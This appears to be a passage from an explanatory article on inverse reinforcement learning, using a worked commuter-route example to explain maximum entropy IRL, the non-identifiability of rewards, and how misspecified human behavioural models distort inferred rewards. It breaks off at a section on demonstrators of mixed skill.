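# Human trajectories in inverse reinforcement learning: data quality, honesty and incentives

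## What does inverse reinforcement learning take from human trajectories?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person is trying to achieve from recordings of what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action according to how good it is, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Engineers use it when they want a machine to pursue a human goal that people can demonstrate more easily than they can write it down precisely. Driving is the usual example. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remarked that they could drive competently but did not believe they could state how a good driver weighs speed against following distance,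 lane changes and other factors.

The demonstrator is the person whose behaviour is recorded, and the collector is the organisation that gathers the recordings and trains on them. A demonstrator may be careless or unskilled, may be paid in a way that rewards the wrong thing, or may have views about what the machine should learn. The damage these problems do depends on what the method extracts from a recording, which in the best-known version of IRL is a short list of averages.

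### Two routes to work

Suppose a commuter can drive to work by the main road or the canal road. A *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the commuter's position. An *action* is a choice available in that state, such as turning left at a junction. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions from home to work. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that someone supplies to a learner as an example of how to act. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state. The rule can be random, such as taking the main road at the junction with a probability of four in five.

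The reward function scores every step of the drive. To keep the inference manageable, researchers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable properties, which they call features. The features here are minutes and noise. Adding up each feature along a whole trajectory gives its *feature counts*, for instance 20 minutes and 3 units of noise. The total reward of a trajectory is then

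reward = −a × minutes − b × noise

where a is the cost of a minute to this commuter and b the cost of a unit of noise. The learner has the map, the feature counts of each route and a record of the trips. It lacks a and b.

### From optimal behaviour to matched averages

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem an early mathematical form. It characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. The set always includes a useless reward function that is zero everywhere. Under that function every route is equally good, so whatever a commuter does is optimal. The assumption of optimal behaviour therefore cannot by itself rule out that the commuter has no preferences.

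Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem by learning a policy without recovering the true reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the average reward a policy earns depends only on its average feature counts. A learner whose policy matches the demonstrator's average counts therefore earns the same reward on the demonstrator's true weights, even if it never learns those weights. In each round, their algorithm finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to a list. It stops once no choice of weights leaves more than a small margin. Some mixture of the listed policies then performs about as well as the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng were explicit that the weights found along the way need not be the right ones. The guarantee is also limited by the demonstrator's skill, so a learner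 that matches a mediocre driver's average feature counts will drive only about as well as that driver.

Matching averages still leaves a choice open, because many different policies, and many mixtures of policies, share the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled it with a principle from statistics. Among all probability distributions over trajectories that reproduce the demonstrated averages, they took the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most spread-out one. It expresses no preference between trajectories beyond what the averages require. The result has a simple form:

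P(trajectory) = exp(w · f) / Z

Here f is the list of feature counts, w is the list of weights, and w · f is the total reward. Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all available trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by about 2.718. The formula is a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their actions.

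To fit the model, the learner picks the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. Write f̄ for the average feature counts of the demonstrations. The average log-probability of a demonstration is

L(w) = w · f̄ − log Z(w)

The slope of the first term with respect to w is f̄. For the second term, differentiating Z brings down a factor f in front of each exponential, and dividing by Z turns the exponentials into probabilities. The slope of log Z is therefore the sum of P(trajectory) × f, the feature counts that the model expects. Putting the two together:

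slope of L = f̄ − expected feature counts under the model

At the best fit the slope is zero, and the learned policy's expected feature counts equal the demonstrated averages.

The demonstrations enter this calculation only through f̄. Suppose one commuter takes the main road on 80 mornings and the canal road on 20. Pooling 80 trips by someone who always takes the main road with 20 by someone who always takes the canal road would give the same averages, and so the same inferred reward. Anyone who can shift the averages can therefore shift the reward, and a manipulative demonstrator would do so.

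The derivation above suits road networks, where turning left reliably takes the driver left. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation for settings where chance affects what happens next. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, lets each choice depend only on what the person could have observed by then. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

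### The example in numbers

On weekday mornings the main road takes 20 minutes and the canal road takes 25, and the two are equally noisy. The commuter takes the main road on 80 of 100 mornings. Under the maximum entropy model, the odds of taking the main road over the canal road are exp(5a), where a is the weight on each minute saved. The observed odds are 80 to 20, or 4, so a = ln(4)/5, about 0.277 per minute.

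Comparing feature counts confirms that a is 0.277. The recorded mornings average 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 25 = 21 minutes. If a were zero, the model would split the trips evenly and predict an average of 22.5 minutes, which is too high, so the fit raises a. If a were 0.5, the model would put 92 per cent of trips on the main road and predict about 20.4 minutes, which is too low, so the fit lowers a. At 0.277, the model predicts the recorded average of 21 minutes.

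In the evening the two routes take equally long, but the canal road is quieter by one unit, and the commuter takes it 80 times in 100. So exp(b) = 80/20 = 4, and b = ln(4), or about 1.386. Dividing 1.386 by 0.277 gives 5, which means this commuter would accept up to five extra minutes to avoid one unit of noise. The collector needs both sets of choices to learn this exchange rate, because the mornings show only the weight on time and the evenings only the weight on noise. With both weights, the model can also predict choices that nobody has recorded. If roadworks made the canal road three minutes slower in the evening but left it one unit quieter, its advantage would be 1.386 − 3 × 0.277, or about 0.55, and the model would predict that the commuter takes it 64 times in 100.

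All of these numbers depend on the commuter's choices varying. Had the commuter chosen the main road on all 100 mornings, the odds would be infinite and no finite value of a would fit, which is one reason practitioners penalise large weights. The 20 mornings on the canal road limit how much weight the model gives to five minutes. If those mornings were lapses of attention, the calculation would still lower the estimate of how much the commuter values time.

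Ziebart and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to taxi routes in Pittsburgh. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and matched it to a map with over 300,000 road segments. They described each path by 22 feature counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They split the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent of them as too short, too circular or too noisy. On trips held back for testing, the route that their model rated most likely covered 78.8 per cent of the distance driven, against 72.4 per cent for a model that predicted the fastest route. The gain is modest because travel time alone already predicts most of the distance driven.

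### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The maximum entropy model rules out the zero reward, which would predict an even split between the routes, but it does not single out one reward function. Adding 10 points to the reward of every trajectory multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels against Z. Adding a constant to every *step* cancels only if all the trajectories have the same number of steps; otherwise it favours the long ones or the short ones. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note the same ambiguity in rewards learned from people's preferences, and point out that fixing the reward of one reference action removes it.

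Doubling both weights doesn't change the choices of a commuter who always takes the best route. In the maximum entropy model, it changes the prediction from 80 trips in 100 to 94, so the data can determine the scale of the weights, but only because the formula fixes how erratic people are. A commuter with doubled weights w who was also twice as erratic would choose according to exp(w · f / 2) and produce exactly the same record. The figure of 0.277 therefore means little by itself, but the five-minute value of quiet is a ratio of the weights, so it doesn't depend on their scale.

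A third freedom is called shaping. Suppose a reward function adds three points when the commuter arrives at a bridge and subtracts three on departure, so that crossing the bridge doesn't change a route's total. In general, one can assign any number Φ to each state and add Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step. Along a trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start), which is the same for every route between the same two places. Two reward functions can therefore differ at every step and still rank the routes for any trip the same way. Someone who inspected the inferred reward to learn how the commuter feels about bridges could draw a meaningless conclusion.

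The recordings can add another ambiguity. Suppose the shorter morning route had also always been one unit quieter. The data would then determine only the sum 5a + b = ln(4). A commuter who cares only about time would fit the data perfectly, and so would one who cares only about noise. Even a thousand more mornings of the same kind would not distinguish the two commuters, but a few evenings would.

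*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. Ten times the data therefore cuts the squared error to about a tenth. The theorem gives little or no weight to error in directions that the behaviour cannot reveal, such as a trade-off between time and noise when the two always move together. It also measures error against the weights that fit best within the assumed model, which may not be the person's actual weights. More trajectories therefore reduce sampling noise but do not correct a behavioural model that misdescribes the people it is fitted to.

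The choice of behavioural model affects the predicted probability of each path even when the reward is known. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Their model assigns each path a probability of one third. An alternative model, in which the driver makes a new choice at each junction, gives the separate path one half and the other two a quarter each. A learner that uses the wrong model will infer preferences from differences that are due only to the road layout.

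### Copying, inferring and comparing

The direct alternative to IRL is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the recordings without inferring a reward. From the commuter's record, it would learn to take the main road on 80 per cent of mornings. That is sufficient until the main road closes or the commuter changes jobs, whereas the weights IRL infers for minutes and noise would still rank the new options. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists as a main attraction of IRL that a reward function is succinct and carries over to another agent or a somewhat altered setting. Abbeel and Ng make the point with motorway driving, where replaying a recorded trajectory would fail because the traffic is different every time.

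Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is equivalent to IRL with a particular set of candidate rewards, namely the logarithms of the probabilities that the permitted policies assign to actions. IRL adds the freedom to restrict that set, for example to rewards that depend only on minutes and noise, and it uses knowledge about where each action leads.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result for language models. Developers commonly train these models by supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in example answers. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Li and colleagues prove that this training is a special case of an IRL method, so the finished model contains a reward for every token, unique up to shaping. They extract this reward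 by comparing the finished model's log-probabilities with those of a half-trained copy. In one example, they changed a multiplier in a correct overtime-pay calculation from 1.2 to 2.2, and the extracted reward dropped at the wrong digit.

Rewards can also be inferred from comparisons. A collector shows a person two answers, or two routes, and asks which is better. The usual model, which Zeng and colleagues trace to the study of perception and of urban transport, sets the probability of preferring A to B at exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)), where r is the reward. When there are only two routes, this is the same as the maximum entropy formula. A commuter who ticks "main road" on 80 questionnaires out of 100 therefore yields the same reward difference, ln(4), as one who drives it on 80 trips out of 100.

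Comparisons and demonstrations differ more in practice than in their mathematics. In a comparison, the collector chooses both items and the person only judges them. A demonstration requires the person to produce something good, which the learner weighs against everything else the person might have done. The learner therefore needs a complete list of the available actions, an assumption that Zeng and colleagues single out as a limitation. If a commuter doesn't take the canal road because they have never heard of it, the formula still implies that they dislike it.

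### Present uses

Much of the recent work concerns language models. Reinforcement learning has improved their reasoning on tasks where a program can check the answer, and IRL can take its place where there is no such checker but there are good examples. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains one model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and writes an answer, and the critic sees that answer beside the demonstrated one and has to pick out the demonstration or declare a tie. The critic earns reward for being right and the policy for fooling it. As before, the underlying gradient raises the learned reward on demonstrated answers and lowers it on the policy's own, until the two become hard to tell apart.

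On a puzzle in which four numbers must be combined to make 24, a small model trained this way solved 54.4 per cent of the problems, compared with 40.7 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 57.7 per cent when training had access to a checker. On general mathematics problems, a larger model reached 57.5 per cent, compared with 66.2 per cent with a checker. In poetry, which has no checker, a judging model rated the trained model's poem above the human original in 25 per cent of cases, up from 5.9 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. But the learned reward is hard to inspect. Cai and colleagues report that the critic may rate very different answers as better at different points in training, and that they could not extract a stable set of criteria from it.

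Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a reward for each token of the reasoning itself. They train a critic to separate good reasoning from bad. The good examples are the demonstrations and any of the model's own attempts that reach the same final answer. The bad examples are attempts that reach a different answer and demonstrations they deliberately corrupted. Training on the learned reward beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and task, counting the best variant of the method in each. Ranking several attempts by the reward raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points. The method relies heavily on the demonstrator's final answer, so if that answer is wrong, the model's correct attempts are labeled as bad examples.

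A reward can also be a readable program. In *GRACE* (2026), Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues have a language model write candidate reward functions in Python. They score each candidate by whether it gives high values to demonstrated states and low values to others, then have the model revise the weaker parts over many generations. In a grid-world game, GRACE with eight demonstrations per task matched or beat an older adversarial method that had 2,000. When the task was to open two doors in order, agents trained on the written reward always succeeded, while those trained with the older method succeeded 37 per cent of the time. The approach works poorly when a state is a long array of numbers, as with a simulated humanoid body.

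Human trajectories appeal to robotics researchers because there is so much video of people doing household tasks. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) train a model on such video to predict how points on the relevant object will move next, then reward a robot when the object moves as predicted. They call this visual reward learning and distinguish it from IRL in the narrow sense, because a video shows the results of actions but not the actions themselves. After about an hour of practice, a robot's success rate at opening a microwave rose from 45 to 77 per cent.

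The choice of reward was partly a response to how people behave on film, where they hesitate or break off to do something else. An earlier approach values each frame by how soon the task ends, so it gives a lower value to every frame before a pause. The chosen reward scores one step at a time, which confines the error to the pause itself. With the earlier approach, the robot's success rate on the microwave task fell to 23 per cent, below its starting rate.

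These papers usually call their demonstrators experts, whether they are poets, phone users, a scripted program or other language models. When people produced the trajectories, they often did so for some purpose other than teaching the machine being trained.

| Work | What the trajectory is | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Answer to a number puzzle | The language model GPT-5 |
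| | Final answer to a mathematics problem | Reference answers in an existing data set |
| | Poem, paired with a request for it | Human poets; GPT-5 wrote the requests |
| Fanconi and colleagues | Worked solution to an arithmetic problem | People |
| | Chain of clinical reasoning | Language models, with doctors checking quality |
| | Chain of reasoning on broad scientific questions | Language models |
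| Li and colleagues | Reply to an instruction, token by token | Language models |
| Sapora and colleagues | Positions in a grid-world game | A scripted program |
| | Screens of a phone's clock application | Human phone users |
| Verghese and Atkeson | First-person video of household tasks, without recorded actions | People at home and in kitchens |
| | Ten robot runs per task | People operating the robot remotely |

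## How wrong can the inferred reward be when people do not act as assumed?

Honest demonstrators get tired, misjudge distances and overlook options. Maximum entropy IRL allows only for mistakes that follow its formula. *Misspecification* is any mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and how people act. How much it distorts the inferred reward depends at least as much on where the mistakes occur as on how many there are.

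### Careless trips

The commuter of the previous section took the quieter canal road on 80 of 100 evenings. From those trips and the morning ones, the learner estimated a weight of 0.277 for each minute and 1.386 for each unit of noise, so quiet was worth five minutes. Suppose that on 20 of the 100 evenings the commuter is preoccupied and picks a road at random. The canal road gets 10 of those 20 trips and, as before, four in five of the other 80, or 64, for a total of 74. A learner that does not account for the lapses computes a noise weight of b = ln(74/26), or 1.046, and estimates that quiet is worth 1.046/0.277, or about 3.8 minutes.

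That error can change a decision. Suppose a new route is one unit quieter than the main road but 4.5 minutes longer. Under the commuter's real weights, its advantage is 1.386 − 4.5 × 0.277, or about +0.14, so it is worth taking. Under the inferred weights, the advantage is about −0.20, so the machine rejects it.

If the commuter is just as careless in the mornings, trips on the main road also drop from 80 to 74, and the weight on a minute falls to 1.046/5, or 0.209. Both weights have then shrunk by about a quarter, so quiet is again worth five minutes and the machine accepts the new route.

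The shrinkage is this even only because the two preferences were equally strong. Random trips shrink the inferred strength of a strong preference proportionally more than that of a mild one. When a fifth of trips are random, a route that an attentive commuter would take 95 times in 100 is taken only 86 times, which cuts the inferred reward difference by 38 per cent instead of 25. No route can exceed 90 trips in 100, so the inferred weight on noise can never be larger than ln(9), or 2.20. If the commuter is careless only in the evenings, the learner will never infer that quiet is worth more than 7.9 minutes, even for someone who would drive an extra hour to get it.

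A learner that knew a fifth of the trips were random could take out the 10 chance trips and recover the original 64 out of 80. The obvious next step is for the learner to work out the pattern of mistakes from the same recordings.

### Behaviour alone does not separate preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this cannot work without further assumptions. They describe a person by two things: a reward function R, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The observed policy π is the result of applying one to the other:

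p(R) = π

Even a learner that knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arose, cannot recover R, because for every reward function there is a planner that produces the observed policy. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π. The commuter's evenings are equally consistent with a person who likes quiet and chooses well, one who likes noise and reliably chooses badly, and one who has no preferences and drives by habit.

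The ambiguities in the previous section, such as shaping, are milder than the ambiguity that comes from not knowing the planner. Watching an optimal person in enough different environments removes most of them, but more environments don't help when the planner is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann also use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever policy a machine follows under this uncertainty, some reward function makes its loss at least half as large as the worst loss any policy could incur.

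Scientists usually prefer the simpler of competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair (p, R), and found that it favours the wrong explanations. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that explains the behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Some empty explanations come within a few lines of that minimum. One combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a reward for whatever the person does with a planner that takes the largest reward available at each step, which implies that the commuter wanted every lapse of attention.

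Choosing the simplest explanation also cannot distinguish a reward function from its negative. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back barely lengthens the program and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

These results hold for programming languages in which such operations are short to write. In a contrived language, the sensible explanation could be a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the empty ones. They argue for this from the amount of detail a sensible account needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to specify how strong such effects are. The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend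 on the conjecture.

The theorem applies to a learner that assumes nothing about the planner except simplicity, but people assume more. They judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that do not come from observation, which they call *normative assumptions*. They hope that a small set of these will be enough to learn the rest from data.

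Their poker example shows how such an assumption enters the inference. Alice holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and be judging by her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be reading his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The call fits both accounts. Watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards would settle which is right only if the observer assumes that Alice plays to get what she wants.

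Maximum entropy IRL makes a strong assumption of this kind by fixing the planner in advance. This removes the ambiguity, but the planner will not exactly match how real people act, so users need to know how wrong the inferred reward can be when the planner is only roughly correct.

### When is a small error in the model harmless?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the behavioural model guarantees a small error in the reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here written D. It is the average, over what the person does, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the assumed one, and it is zero when the two agree. On the careless evenings the true shares were 74 and 26 per cent, while the model, given the commuter's real weights, predicts 80 and 20:

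D = 0.74 × ln(0.74/0.80) + 0.26 × ln(0.26/0.20) ≈ 0.0105

Their first result is that when actions are continuous, a small D does not guarantee an accurate inferred reward. For any assumed model and any set of recordings, there is a possible demonstrator whose D is as small as one likes but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

Their example amounts to a person setting a dial somewhere between 0 and 1. A parameter θ determines whether the person prefers low settings (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1), and the learner assumes that the person is noisily rational. The actual person is noisily rational too, except that when θ is almost exactly 0, they wildly overvalue a tiny interval of settings around 1. The learner sees the dial at 1 and infers that θ is near 1, when it is near 0. Because the interval is so narrow, this overvaluation hardly affects D.

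Hong and colleagues reasonably regard this as unlikely in practice. The construction places the quirk exactly where the recorded action falls. That setting is the most probable single point on the dial, but the interval around it is so narrow that the person would almost never choose from it.

Their positive result rules such cases out by assumption and gives a bound:

squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × D

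The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. Ignoring sampling noise, the learner picks the weights that give the behaviour the highest average log-probability. By the definition of c, moving from those weights to the true ones lowers that average by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. The drop cannot exceed D, the gap between the average under the true weights and the average under a perfect description of the behaviour, because no weights can give a higher average than the perfect description. Combining these two limits on the drop gives the bound.

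For the careless evenings, c is at least 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 over the relevant range. The bound then allows a squared error of up to 0.132, or an error of 0.36 in the weight on noise. The actual error was 1.386 − 1.046 = 0.34, just under the bound. Even a very small divergence can matter, since a D of about 0.01 lowered the inferred weight by a quarter.

The bound assumes that the recordings determine a unique reward function and that a condition called strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues explain that this roughly means that once an action starts to become less appealing as a reward parameter rises, it must not become more appealing again as the parameter rises further. They found a simple violation on a small grid, where going up is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

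They also applied the bound to two common human errors, short-sightedness and false beliefs about where actions lead. IRL usually discounts the future by a factor γ per step, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much, and a short-sighted person has a lower γ than the learner assumes. In both cases D grows at most in proportion to the size of the error, but the constants are large. For false beliefs the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 2,500 at the value of 0.98 that they used in their grid experiments. A bound that loose is of little use for judging any particular case, so the experiments are more informative.

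In the grid experiments, a simulated person could walk past squares of lava to a distant goal or take a smaller reward at a nearer waypoint. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going astray. Simulated people who underestimated that chance headed for the goal too often, and short-sighted ones stopped at the waypoint too often. The learner assumed that people made neither error. In all three layouts, when behaviour diverged only slightly from what the learner assumed, the inferred value of the goal was only slightly wrong. The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the simulated pilots misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly.

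Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then inferred where the player was trying to land, using a series of behavioural models that ranged from near-optimal play to this imitation. The error shrank gradually as the models got closer to the imitation.

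This evidence is encouraging but narrow. The series was built to end at the correct model, so the error had to be small by the end, and the informative finding is that it fell steadily. The learner had to infer only one number, the position of the pad. Pooling ten players also hides the differences between them, which a collector who fits one model to many people would have to deal with.

### Which errors can a model tolerate?

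Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measured errors in the reward differently. Hong and colleagues used the ordinary distance between weights, which treats doubling every weight as a large error even though the ranking of routes stays the same. It also treats a faint liking for quiet as close to a faint dislike of it, even though the two rank the routes in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate first remove the parts of a reward function that cannot affect how it ranks policies, such as shaping, and then scale the rest to a standard size. Their distance d runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in reverse. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

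Let f be the behavioural model that the learner assumes and g the way people really turn rewards into behaviour. For the standard noisy models, Skalse and Abate proved that the inferred reward is always within a distance ε of the truth if and only if

g(R) = f(t(R)), with d(R, t(R)) ≤ ε for every reward function R

Here t is a rule that replaces each reward function with another. A person with reward R must behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward. The learner will infer that second reward, so the error is the distance between the two. On the careless evenings, the commuter behaves exactly like an attentive person whose weight on noise is 1.046. The model is robust to that carelessness only if the corresponding t makes a small change to the reward whatever the commuter's real weights are.

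The formula is exact but hard to apply directly, so *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also works out what it permits in particular cases. If the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly, a model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification. The two standard noisy models, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, tolerate only a wrong noise level. That error just multiplies the reward by a constant, as happened when the commuter was equally careless at both ends of the day.

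If the inferred reward only has to identify the best policies, the Boltzmann model is far more robust. It works for any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring and the best action in each situation is the most likely one. The commuter who is careless only in the evenings meets that condition, since they still choose the canal road more often, and the learner ranks it first among the roads it has seen. The learner goes wrong on the new route, where it needs the exact trade-off between minutes and noise, because the guarantee doesn't extend to new routes.

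Errors in the discount factor, γ, are much more serious in this analysis. Suppose a driver can go straight to the office or stop at a café on the way. Take any reward function, add 950 points for arriving at the café and subtract 1,000 for going on from there to the office. For a person whose γ is 0.95, these changes cancel out, because the loss comes one step later and counts for 0.95 × 1,000 = 950. That person would therefore behave the same way under either reward function. At a γ of 0.96, the same changes add up to 950 − 960 = −10 points for the café. A learner that assumes 0.96 receives the same data from a person with the original rewards and a person with the altered ones. It infers the same rewards for both, so it misjudges the café by at least five points for one of them. A smaller error in γ produces the same gap when the rewards are larger.

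Skalse and Abate proved that in any environment where actions make a difference, any error in the discount factor γ, however small, rules out a guarantee better than ε = 0.5. A bound that loose would allow the inferred reward to be practically unrelated to the true one.

The same holds for errors about where actions lead. Suppose a grid is slippery, so that a step to the right ends up straight to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for each outcome. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point per step, so they produce the same behaviour on this grid. If the grid were not slippery and every step went straight, the first would reward going right and the second would penalise it. A learner that wrongly assumes the grid is not slippery cannot tell which of the two reward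 functions the person has.

The last result is that small disturbances of any kind can reverse the inferred reward. Someone who takes the canal road on 501 of 1,000 trips appears to like it slightly, but with two fewer trips they would appear to dislike it slightly. Skalse and Abate concede that people this close to indifferent are not much of a worry. But they show that the problem remains if one considers only reward functions of some fixed size, because large numbers in a reward function can cancel out and leave a tiny remainder that determines which option is preferred.

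Hong and colleagues proved that small errors in γ do limited harm, while Skalse and Abate proved that they can do almost unlimited harm. The theorems are compatible because they cover different sets of reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that the recordings determine a single reward function, whereas Skalse and Abate allow every possible one, including those with huge rewards that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate say the uniqueness assumption is false in most real cases, and they call strong log-concavity opaque. But their analysis is worst-case, so a single contrived pair of reward functions is enough to defeat a guarantee. They acknowledge that restricting the permitted reward functions might avoid some of the negative results, provided the restricted set still contains the true one. A learner whose reward functions depend only on minutes and noise cannot represent the café bonus,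 so that example cannot mislead it, but it will also miss anything else the commuter cares about.

### Options the person never considered

A learner that is wrong about which options a person considered can infer the wrong reward even from a sensible choice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they prefer flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

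Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing grids that contained lava. Each person chose the best path from their own list of options, and the learner interpreted the choice as if it came from a different list. They measured the loss as the reward lost by acting on what the learner inferred instead of what it would have inferred with the right list. A negative loss means the wrong list happened to help. The researchers ran 24 cases of each kind.

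| How the learner's list differs from the person's | Did the person have the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves some options out | Yes | 0.04 |
| It adds options | Yes | −0.04 |
| It leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| It adds options | No | 0.23 |
| It leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, since a wrong list often didn't change which path the learner ranked best. The top two rows have opposite figures because swapping the person's list with the learner's turns a case of one kind into a case of the other, with exactly the opposite loss. Freedman and colleagues prove that these losses cancel on average when each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse and the person would choose the same path from either list.

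The bottom row is much worse because the learner can infer the reverse of the truth. In one case the person disliked lava and long journeys but had only two bad paths to choose from, and picked the one with slightly less lava. Every other path on the learner's list was shorter and had less lava, so the learner concluded that the person wanted lava and long journeys. The largest loss of this kind was 24.7, about fifteen times the largest loss in the row above.

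This reversal can happen only if the person's choice is the worst item on the learner's list. It cannot happen if the list includes everything the person considered, as long as they considered at least one worse option. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a long list. This makes a disastrous inference less likely, but the learner can still make ordinary mistakes, as it does with the peanut shopper. If the person does something that isn't on the list, the learner can detect that the list is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on some safe behaviour.

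They drew most of these lists at random, but people don't overlook things at random. In a more realistic test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as someone might if they took "goal" to mean the end of the journey. The learner also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This one difference led to a loss of 0.67, more than the average in every row except the last.

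### When mistakes are informative

Mistakes can also help the learner. It could estimate how much the commuter values five minutes only because the commuter took the slower road on 20 mornings. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that many systematic biases help in a similar way if the learner knows about them.

A rational planner values an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes next, and takes the action with the highest total. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this calculation at a time to produce eight kinds of irrational person. For example, lowering the discount factor makes the person short-sighted, and inflating the probability of good outcomes makes them optimistic. They simulated these people in 20 small random environments. The learner knew the exact form and strength of the bias, and had to infer which of 64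 reward functions the person had.

With 30 recorded steps, seven of the eight biases led to better inference than perfect rationality did when each was set to its most favourable strength. Optimism improved it most, and only a distorted perception of gains and losses failed to improve it. At other strengths, especially the extremes, many of the biases made inference worse.

Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's reward than rational behaviour does. In a driving example, a driver with foresight merges and stays in lane whether or not they care about speed, because that is the best plan either way. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they like speed and stays put if they don't, so only the short-sighted driver's behaviour reveals their preference. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments rational behaviour carries no information about the reward,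 while some form of irrational behaviour carries as much as possible.

The benefit depends on the learner having the right model of how people act. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat systematically biased people as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the recordings and kept its initial guess. All of this evidence comes from simulations because, as the researchers explain, nobody has independent access to a real person's reward function to check the inferred one against.

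Armstrong and Mindermann argue that knowledge of the bias cannot come from the trajectories alone. But it need not be exact. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A collector who knows from other evidence that people are short-sighted can therefore use that knowledge without knowing how short-sighted they are.

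## Can a sound reward be learned from demonstrators of mixed quality?

Trajectories rarely all come from one person, and when the demonstrators vary in skill, ordinary maximum entropy IRL averages over them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) prove that when everyone supplies the same number of trajectories, the learned policy's reward equals the demonstrators' average reward. Each below-average demonstrator therefore lowers that reward, even if the others have already shown everything the learner needs.

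Researchers have tried four ways to do better than the average. Each needs information that the trajectories do not contain, because behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes.

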